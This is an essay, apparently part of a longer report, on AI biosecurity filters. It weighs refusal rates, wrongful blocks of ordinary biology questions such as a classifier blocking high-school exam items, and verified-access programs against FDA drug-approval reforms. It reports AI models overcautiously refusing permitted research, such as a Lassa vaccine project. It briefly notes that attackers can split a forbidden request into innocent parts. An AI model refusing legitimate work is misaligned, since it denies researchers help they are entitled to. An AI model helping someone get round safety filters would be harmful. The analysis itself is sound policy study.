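A filter can refuse more risky questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July, after Google had changed its safeguards. The model refused 45.5% of risky questions in May and 73.5% in July, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

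Fable 5's filter was much worse when the model launched. The informal *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model on 120 ordinary exam questions in June 2026, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 virology questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample was small, and the test came before Anthropic loosened the filter.

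Anthropic's main published figure is the 85% cut in diverted biology questions it reported in August. Because the figure is relative, it doesn't show what share of harmless questions the filter still diverts. Anthropic also says it keeps a safety margin, so the filter blocks some questions that are very likely harmless. Diverted questions go to Opus 5, so users normally still get help and lose only the difference between the two models.

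Researchers' stories show where the remaining refusals do the most damage. After an increase in Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa, the Nigerian government called on researchers to develop vaccines. One who responded wanted to use the genetic sequences of local strains to choose which parts of the virus a vaccine should present to the immune system. The researcher says ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, but the Chinese model DeepSeek helped with the design. The researcher is now ready to attach the chosen pieces to bacteriophages for testing.

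The design has not yet been shown to work in the laboratory, and we don't know from the story how much time the refusals took up. But the story shows that filters can most hinder people studying dangerous diseases that are common in poorer countries, because they are more likely than cancer researchers to need the vocabulary that triggers the filters.

### Who pays for a filter

Suppose a million people use an AI system and 10 of them want to cause an outbreak. A filter that blocks 90% of those 10 and 2% of everyone else would block 9 malicious users and about 20,000 innocent ones. Only about 1 in 2,200 of the people it blocks would be malicious.

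Attackers are so rare that nearly everyone the filter blocks is harmless. If the developer cut wrongful blocks by 85%, to 0.3% of harmless users, the filter would still block 3,000 of them to stop the same 9 attackers. Catching the tenth attacker would add little by comparison, so a developer with limited time may do more good by reducing wrongful blocks.

Wrongful blocks also fall unevenly across users, which the 2% average does not show. If 50,000 of the million users were professional biologists and they received nearly all the wrongful blocks, the filter would stop about two in five of them, while most other users would never notice it.

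The filter could still be worth having despite these numbers. Suppose that stopping one malicious user lowers the chance of a major epidemic by 1 in 100,000. With the fattest tail in the earlier comparison, the average epidemic kills 28 million people, so stopping nine attackers saves about 2,500 lives. To cancel that benefit, the wrongful blocks would have to cause one death for every eight people blocked, which is hard to believe. With the thinnest tail, the average epidemic kills 200,000 people, so the filter saves 18 lives and the break-even point is one death for every 1,100 people blocked. That would still be a high rate, since people can often ask their questions elsewhere, but it is less implausible if some of them are developing vaccines.

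The benefit of a restriction also depends on blocked attackers giving up, so it shrinks if most of them move to an open model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. No open model in its test refused even half of the risky questions.

A better filter would need to judge people's purposes as well as their words. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity at the FBI, describes the same difficulty in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026). Officials working out how companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA asked what people were ordering and why. They made lists of dangerous sequences to answer the first question but did much less to answer the second.

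### When a restriction raises the risk

The strongest remaining argument about lost benefits concerns countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs, tests and detection systems that limit an outbreak. A filter that slows vaccine research may increase the harm it is meant to prevent, whereas one that slows cancer research accepts one kind of harm to reduce another.

Filters are especially likely to affect this kind of research. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses enter cells and escape the immune system, which an attacker might also want to know. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they are trying to stop. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the gap between refusals of routine work and of hazards widened as the organisms involved became more dangerous. The saponin question and the Lassa project were both about infectious disease.

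Expected deaths from an epidemic are its probability multiplied by its death toll. Suppose that a restriction cuts the probability by a fraction *x*, but the loss of countermeasures raises the toll by a fraction *y*. The restriction saves lives only if

(1 − *x*) × (1 + *y*) < 1

The forecasters estimated that safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If human-caused epidemics were the only danger, a filter would cancel that benefit only if it weakened countermeasures enough to more than triple the death toll of each epidemic, which no filter is likely to do.

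But countermeasures also work against natural pandemics, which limits on AI don't prevent. If Madhav and colleagues' estimate of deaths from natural pandemics is right, a rise of about 10% in those deaths would cancel the safeguards' benefit, even with the fattest-tailed distribution.

A narrow filter probably wouldn't have that large an effect. Researchers have substitutes, and design is often not the slowest part of making a vaccine. Moderna had its COVID-19 vaccine design by January 2020, so a better design tool would have saved the company little time. AI may help more before an outbreak, by finding vaccine targets in neglected families of viruses or spotting an unusual infection in sequencing data. Claude's successful designs in the protein experiment included binders for a surface protein of the deadly Nipah virus. An effect of that size would be much more plausible if a broad restriction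 kept most infectious disease researchers from using the best models for years.

### Whether the danger comes first

Some people argue that faster biology would make the world less safe even if AI systems refused every dangerous request. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) claims that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that could wipe out humanity, but that scientific progress will eventually supply that knowledge, and AI will make this happen sooner. The essay argues that researchers can't advance biology without also learning the dangerous parts, and that if AI packed a century of progress into a decade, governments would have far less time to prepare. It concludes that speeding up AI is a poor way to protect people from engineered diseases.

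An AI tool could also speed up an attack more than the defense against it. A vaccine has to pass trials, and then factories have to make it and health workers have to give it to millions of people. Those steps offset much of the time AI saves in design. An attacker doesn't need trials or a regulator's approval, but is still slowed by the need for materials and the laboratory skill that most novices in the 2025 trial lacked.

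Commenters on the essay raised two useful objections. One said that early access to Mythos gave people who defend computer systems a head start. Another suggested directing AI toward defense, for example by collecting data and training models for disease monitoring. A third commenter doubted that this would go as well as it had in software, because nobody knows whether defenders have the advantage in biology.

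The essay's argument is strongest when applied to extinction. Ordinary epidemics are already possible, so better countermeasures would save lives now, whatever new dangers appear later. The order of events matters most for new, dangerous abilities, and the essay gives a reason to keep those from the general public. That reason is much weaker for people who build defenses, if verified access can identify them.

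In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models and had just enrolled the first participants in a separate program for life scientists. It has since opened Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as its most capable model for life-science research, to organizations that pass its checks.

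## Do the causes and cures of drug lag apply to AI restrictions?

Critics of the FDA have long argued that fear of blame makes regulators refuse approval too often. If the same fear makes AI companies deny too many laboratories access to a model like Mythos 5.2, the reforms that sped up drug approval might help there too.

### Blame and the insulin approval

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* illustrates the problem with an imaginary boy, Tommy from Saginaw, Michigan. If a new drug kills Tommy, reporters interview his parents and people ask who approved it. If Tommy dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never hear of the drug. Patients can't sue FDA reviewers for negligence, so reviewers mostly have public disgrace to fear, and that follows only from approving a harmful drug. Caution can even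 be honored, as when President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal in 1962 for holding back thalidomide.

The physician Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, gives an example. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made with genetically engineered bacteria. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If something went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

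The story is good evidence of the motive but weak evidence of the harm from delay. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the supervisor's worry delayed it by weeks at most. Miller was also campaigning for looser rules when he told the story.

Even a moderate bias can matter, though. Suppose a drug has a one in ten chance of being bad and would otherwise save 500 lives a year, and testing it takes a year. By the earlier inequality, waiting saves lives only if a bad drug would kill more than 4,500 people. But an official who counts one visible death as heavily as ten invisible ones would wait if a bad drug would kill more than 450.

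The bias weakens when the people waiting are organized. AIDS patients embarrassed the FDA in the 1980s. In 2016, after families campaigned for eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, the agency approved it over the objections of its own reviewers.

### Too strict for some diseases, too loose for others

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) asked how much evidence regulators should require for drugs that treat each disease. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of looking effective in a trial by luck. In a trial of a given size, lowering that percentage keeps out more useless drugs but also makes good ones more likely to fail. Isakov and her co-authors estimated the harm from each kind of error, using American data on the death and disability that each disease causes, and calculated the percentage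 that minimizes total harm.

For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best percentage was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, about half the usual standard. So the FDA's standard is far too strict for some deadly diseases and somewhat too loose for milder ones. The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for many deadly diseases, so these figures overstate the real gap.

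A biology filter that is equally strict about every subject would make the same mistake, refusing too many requests about snake venom and too few about viruses that could cause a pandemic. Fear of blame probably makes this worse, because a filter that reacts to alarming words protects a company from embarrassment even if it doesn't block the most dangerous help.

### Who decides for AI

An AI developer earns money from every release, while FDA officials earn nothing when a drug goes on sale. The developer would also pay for only a small part of the harm to strangers, which favors too little caution. But it can also suffer from bad publicity that depends little on the actual danger. When Anthropic reported blocking suspicious accounts in September 2026, McPhillips's story about it ran under a headline about bioweapons. Companies that look for misuse and report it attract such headlines, which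 they could avoid by never looking.

These two pressures fit into a pair of inequalities. Suppose a developer is considering whether to loosen a biology filter. Let *m* be the profit it expects, *B* the benefit to everyone else and *e* the expected harm to other people, all in money. Let *s* be the share of that harm the company would have to pay for, and *c* the expected cost to the company of bad publicity, lawsuits and government action even if no outbreak happens. Loosening the filter is good for society if

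*m* + *B* > *e*

but it is good for the company only if

*m* > *s* × *e* + *c*

The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars, with *s* at 5% and *c* at $20 million.

| Situation | Profit (*m*) | Benefit to others (*B*) | Harm to others (*e*) | Cost to the company | Company's choice | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small market, modest danger** | 5 | 100 | 40 | 22 | Keep the filter | Loosen it |
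| **Large market, serious danger** | 200 | 300 | 2,000 | 120 | Loosen it | Keep the filter |

The same company is too cautious in the first row and too reckless in the second. The share *s* also shrinks as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A drug maker could compensate the victims of most drug accidents, but no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic that killed millions. Developers therefore have the least financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which account for most of the expected deaths if the distribution of harms has a fat tail.

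For general-purpose chatbots, biology looks more like the first row. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimated that questions about pathogens made up only 0.85% of queries to Claude, so blocking all of them would lose a developer few sales. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 so that it could sell the model for everything else, which makes commercial sense given this estimate.

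Government pressure adds to the caution. After the export controls of June 2026 took two models offline, Anthropic had good reason to avoid another dispute. Anthropic says it has been building its access program for biologists with the US government, so officials who also fear bad publicity have a part in the decision.

But the market is growing. OpenAI sells a family of life-science models called GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic has set up a biology laboratory and wants to find treatments for rare diseases, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). If a developer with its own drug program lets its scientists use a model without filters, overly strict filters for everyone else hold back its competitors. The FDA doesn't have this conflict of interest because it doesn't sell drugs.

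For now, the leading American companies seem mostly cautious when the public or a small laboratory asks about biology. The pressure to be open is stronger with large customers who pay well, and among developers of open-weight models, which refuse little. Reforms that only push developers to grant more requests would therefore reduce excessive caution but worsen excessive openness.

### Deadlines

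Approval times roughly halved in the decade after the 1992 user fee law set target dates for FDA reviews, and the faster reviews probably saved more life-years than they lost. Critics of the agency also point out that it withdrew more drugs afterwards only because it had approved more, and that the rate of withdrawals did not rise.

Problems near a deadline may not show up in an overall rate. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before the target dates. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal of drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Difficult drugs may also take the longest to review, which would mean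 the rush didn't cause all of the problems.

An AI model faces no comparable queue before release, and the government's voluntary assessment already has a 30-day limit. Biologists are more likely to wait for a decision on verified access. Anthropic aims to answer applicants to its cybersecurity program within seven business days, but OpenAI's instructions for its biology program don't give a target response time.

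AI companies could easily copy the use of deadlines, but they would need enough staff to meet them. A reviewer who runs out of time will probably refuse a request, since refusing is unlikely to bring any blame. Companies would also need a rule for missed deadlines. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA didn't respond in time. Automatic access would be reckless for work on pandemic viruses, but an AI company could reasonably grant temporary access to a less sensitive tier when its reply is late.

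### Early access for the sick, verified access for researchers

Since 1987 the FDA has had a formal route for seriously ill patients to get drugs before approval. A doctor must apply, the patient must have no good alternative, and the manufacturer must agree to supply the drug. The agency authorizes about 99% of these requests. Patients who don't get a drug this way have often been turned down by the company.

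Verified access also keeps a general rule while exempting the people it hurts most. A dying patient bears most of the risk of an unproven drug, so the FDA can focus on how badly the patient needs it. But an AI company has to judge whether an applicant might endanger other people, and it can't tell that from how urgently the applicant needs access.

Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, explains why a filter can't determine from a question alone whether the person asking it means harm. Someone who asks which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognize may be designing a vaccine or trying to evade one. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into several innocent ones. Users can easily lie about their purpose, but faking an identity check or an official biosafety certificate is much harder. Wybitul would leave basic knowledge open to all, require identification for moderately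 risky subjects and require a certificate for the riskiest. An identity check costs less than $2 per user.

Wybitul argues that verification can't leave honest users worse off if developers ask for it only where they would otherwise refuse, since anyone who dislikes the checks can accept the refusal. This assumes that offering verification doesn't change the public filter. But a developer that gives professionals separate access has less reason to make the public filter more precise. Anthropic, for example, promised to close Fable 5's gap in professional biology through verified access, not by letting the ordinary model answer those questions.

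### OpenAI's program in detail

OpenAI offers biologists more than one level of fuller access, described in its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

| Level | What users get |
|---|---|
| **Trusted Access for Biology Research** | OpenAI's ordinary models for approved biology work |
| **Rosalind Discovery** | A specialized model for everyday tasks such as analyzing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring than the Research level |
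| **Rosalind Research** | More capable versions for advanced biology, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organizations |

Only organizations can apply for GPT-Rosalind. An applicant must either have a business agreement with OpenAI or be a laboratory at an American university applying through a separate academic plan. An organization approved for Discovery needs another review to get Research. Organizations may use the models only for internal work and can't build them into products for their customers.

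For the ordinary models, OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to sign for the organization, and whether the research fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and public health. For the early version of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* also required a government ID check, a clear public benefit, ways to report misconduct, and a named person responsible for safety. Verified users still face limits. In an earlier special access program, OpenAI let its models give fuller answers on sensitive topics but continued to block help with weapons.

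Organizations in the trusted access program still have obligations after approval. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues because someone used the access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

These terms move much of the legal risk from OpenAI to the customer, which may make OpenAI more willing to approve applications. They may also make a university's lawyers reluctant to accept them. A large drug company already has compliance staff and someone to watch for insider threats, but a small laboratory probably doesn't.

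Researchers have complained about OpenAI's biology restrictions on the company's forum, in a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan, who pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for one, wrote that the system blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes as an enterovirus multiplies. A poster worried that the rules would widen the gap between researchers in Brazil and richer laboratories. An immunology student in the United States had already shown OpenAI an ID but couldn't apply for trusted access as an individual, and proposed a yearly check of transcripts, grants and publications instead.

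These complaints are unverified and come from people who were annoyed enough to write, so they don't show how many researchers the program excludes. But the written rules support the general point. The trusted access form doesn't require an existing OpenAI account, but someone must be able to commit the whole institution to the terms. The academic plan covers only American universities, so a Nigerian laboratory working on a Lassa vaccine would need a business agreement to get GPT-Rosalind, even if its work were urgent.

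Wybitul expected certificates to exclude some legitimate researchers and suggested manual approval for them. Anthropic's cybersecurity program lets independent researchers and people who hunt for software flaws apply on their own, so admitting individuals is feasible. A biologist without an institution is harder to check and has no one else watching the work. But many of the people complaining belong to an institution, and for them a letter from a department head might be enough for the less dangerous subjects.

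OpenAI doesn't describe a formal appeal. It tells unsuccessful applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact support if these are unclear. A drug company gets an FDA letter listing the problems with its application, and it can fix them and apply again or dispute the decision with more senior officials. But courts rarely help. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who worked on drug approvals, wrote in 1970 that hardly one judge in a hundred would rule against the agency once it claimed a danger. A refused biologist has even less recourse, since a private company generally doesn't have to justify declining a customer. The easiest improvement would be to give applicants a reason and a second reviewer, perhaps from outside the company.

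The second reviewer should also have no financial stake in the decision. Drug companies pay the FDA's application fee whatever the agency decides, but an AI developer earns money only from applicants it admits. An outside reviewer could catch cases where the developer carelessly approved a rich customer or needlessly refused a poor one.

Checks cannot eliminate the risk from insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That scientist would have passed most credential checks. Verified access makes it harder for strangers to get dangerous help, but it relies on institutions to watch their own staff.

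Some of these burdens are easy to reduce. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives free access to projects that build defenses, such as outbreak monitoring and countermeasures. A company can also offer a weaker model with looser filters. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on its test of designing proteins that bind to a target, and that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A laboratory doing this kind of work would gain little from Mythos 5.2 if it could use Opus 5.5 without interruption.

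### Accepting other countries' approvals

Critics of the FDA have long proposed letting Americans buy any drug that a trusted foreign regulator has approved. Britain moved in this direction in January 2024, when its regulator opened a faster route for medicines that the United States, the European Union or one of several other trusted authorities has already approved. The British regulator still makes its own decision on each medicine.

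This works because the drug and the human body are much the same in both countries, so one country's trial is good evidence for another. No foreign regulator approves AI models for biology, so there is no equivalent approval to accept. A model's release abroad is also weak evidence of its safety, since an outbreak might take years to happen and might never be traced to the model.

Decisions about people transfer better between countries and companies. If a national biosafety authority has already checked a laboratory, AI companies in other countries could accept its certificate instead of repeating the check. Companies could also accept each other's verification. This would help the virologist in Taiwan more than another form from each developer, but anyone wrongly approved by one checker would get access to several models.

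### Patient choice

Replacing approval with warnings doesn't work for pathogens, because the user can't consent for the people an outbreak would infect. Warnings are still appropriate for biology questions that endanger only the user, such as those about the side effects of mixing two medicines. A developer that refuses to answer these questions for fear of a lawsuit is being overcautious, as the FDA has been with drugs, and can't justify the refusal on biosecurity grounds.

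### Watching after release

Drug regulators have learned a lot from monitoring medicines on sale. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress then told the FDA to build a system that searches large collections of health records for signs of harm. Better monitoring makes it safer to approve a drug on less evidence, because officials can catch a mistake sooner.

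AI companies can monitor the use of hosted models more closely than regulators can monitor the use of a drug. A drug's side effects appear only after it has harmed someone, whereas a company may notice a suspicious series of questions before anyone has made anything harmful. This is a good reason to answer more questions and investigate unusual accounts instead of refusing everyone who mentions a virus.

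Data retention and identity checks reduce users' privacy. Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days, including when they use Mythos models, though it is developing a version in which automatic checks run on data that stays in the customer's own systems. Identity checks on consumers can be more intrusive. Techzine reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic may store a scan of a user's ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the face. Wybitul warns that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Biologists with unpublished ideas may also have commercial reasons to worry.

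Monitoring stops working once the weights are public. It also can't measure how often a model harmed someone, as drug regulators can with health records, because a company sees only attempts and has to guess which were dangerous.

### Provisional decisions

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, mainly because of AIDS. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a change in a blood test, if it then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. This brought HIV and cancer drugs to patients years sooner. But provisional approvals can last too long. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 and didn't remove it until 2023, after a larger trial found that it didn't work. By then, Congress had allowed the FDA to require that the confirming trial begin before approval.

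The same arrangement suits a hosted AI model, which its developer can withdraw, but not open weights. It also suits restrictions. A developer that blocks a subject because it can't rule out danger is acting on partial evidence, as the FDA does with an accelerated approval, and it could owe the public a follow-up study by a fixed date. The study should be under way when the restriction begins. Otherwise a temporary block can easily last twelve years, as Makena's approval did.

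### Triggers agreed in advance

Deciding ahead of time what evidence will change a rule is the reform that deals most directly with blame, because officials who follow a published rule can defend themselves whether they act or wait. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes a case from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to tell the president at once, which could have led to spending billions of dollars on vaccines within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual and did not alert the president.

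Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each tied to an action.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| AI helps someone without advanced training solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testers examine models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous sequence designed by AI, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Design tools mark their output so that investigators can trace it |
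| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Governments expand screening at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and of machines that make DNA |

He deliberately leaves out cases where an AI system only answers a dangerous question, because someone still has to turn the answer into a living virus in a laboratory. That choice is sensible because a trigger tied to the virology test on which OpenAI's o3 matched the best experts would have gone off in April 2025, but the laboratory trial that summer found that AI did not significantly help novices.

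The actions in the table all add precautions, and some, such as tracing, may be worth starting before anything goes wrong. But the Cambodian case shows that a good trigger also prevents overreaction. AI restrictions also need triggers for loosening them, such as a freely available model giving the same answers or a trial finding that a model adds little to what people can do without it.

The National Academies' "if-then" plan of 2025 shows how a trigger can fail to prompt a response. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity*, one of the plan's conditions was an AI model that could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself, and the response was to assess the risk of bioweapons. Later that year, researchers used Evo 2 to design bacteriophages. Whether this met the condition depends on what "predictably" means and whether viruses that infect bacteria count. A trigger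 needs a precise definition and someone with a duty to declare that the condition has been met.

Even with a precise trigger, a trial's result will often fall between the thresholds for loosening and tightening a restriction. Suppose a developer promised to loosen a filter if a trial showed, with 95% confidence, that AI less than doubles a novice's chance of success, and to tighten it if the trial showed that AI raises that chance at all. The 2025 laboratory trial would have met neither condition. Its best estimate was that AI didn't help, but its results were also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

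The rule therefore has to state what happens when the evidence is unclear, and that should depend on the subject. For questions about making a virus spread more easily between people, keeping the filter is reasonable, since a mistake could do enormous harm and few researchers need the answers. For antivenoms or routine sequencing, the filter should lapse unless the developer can show that it does some good.
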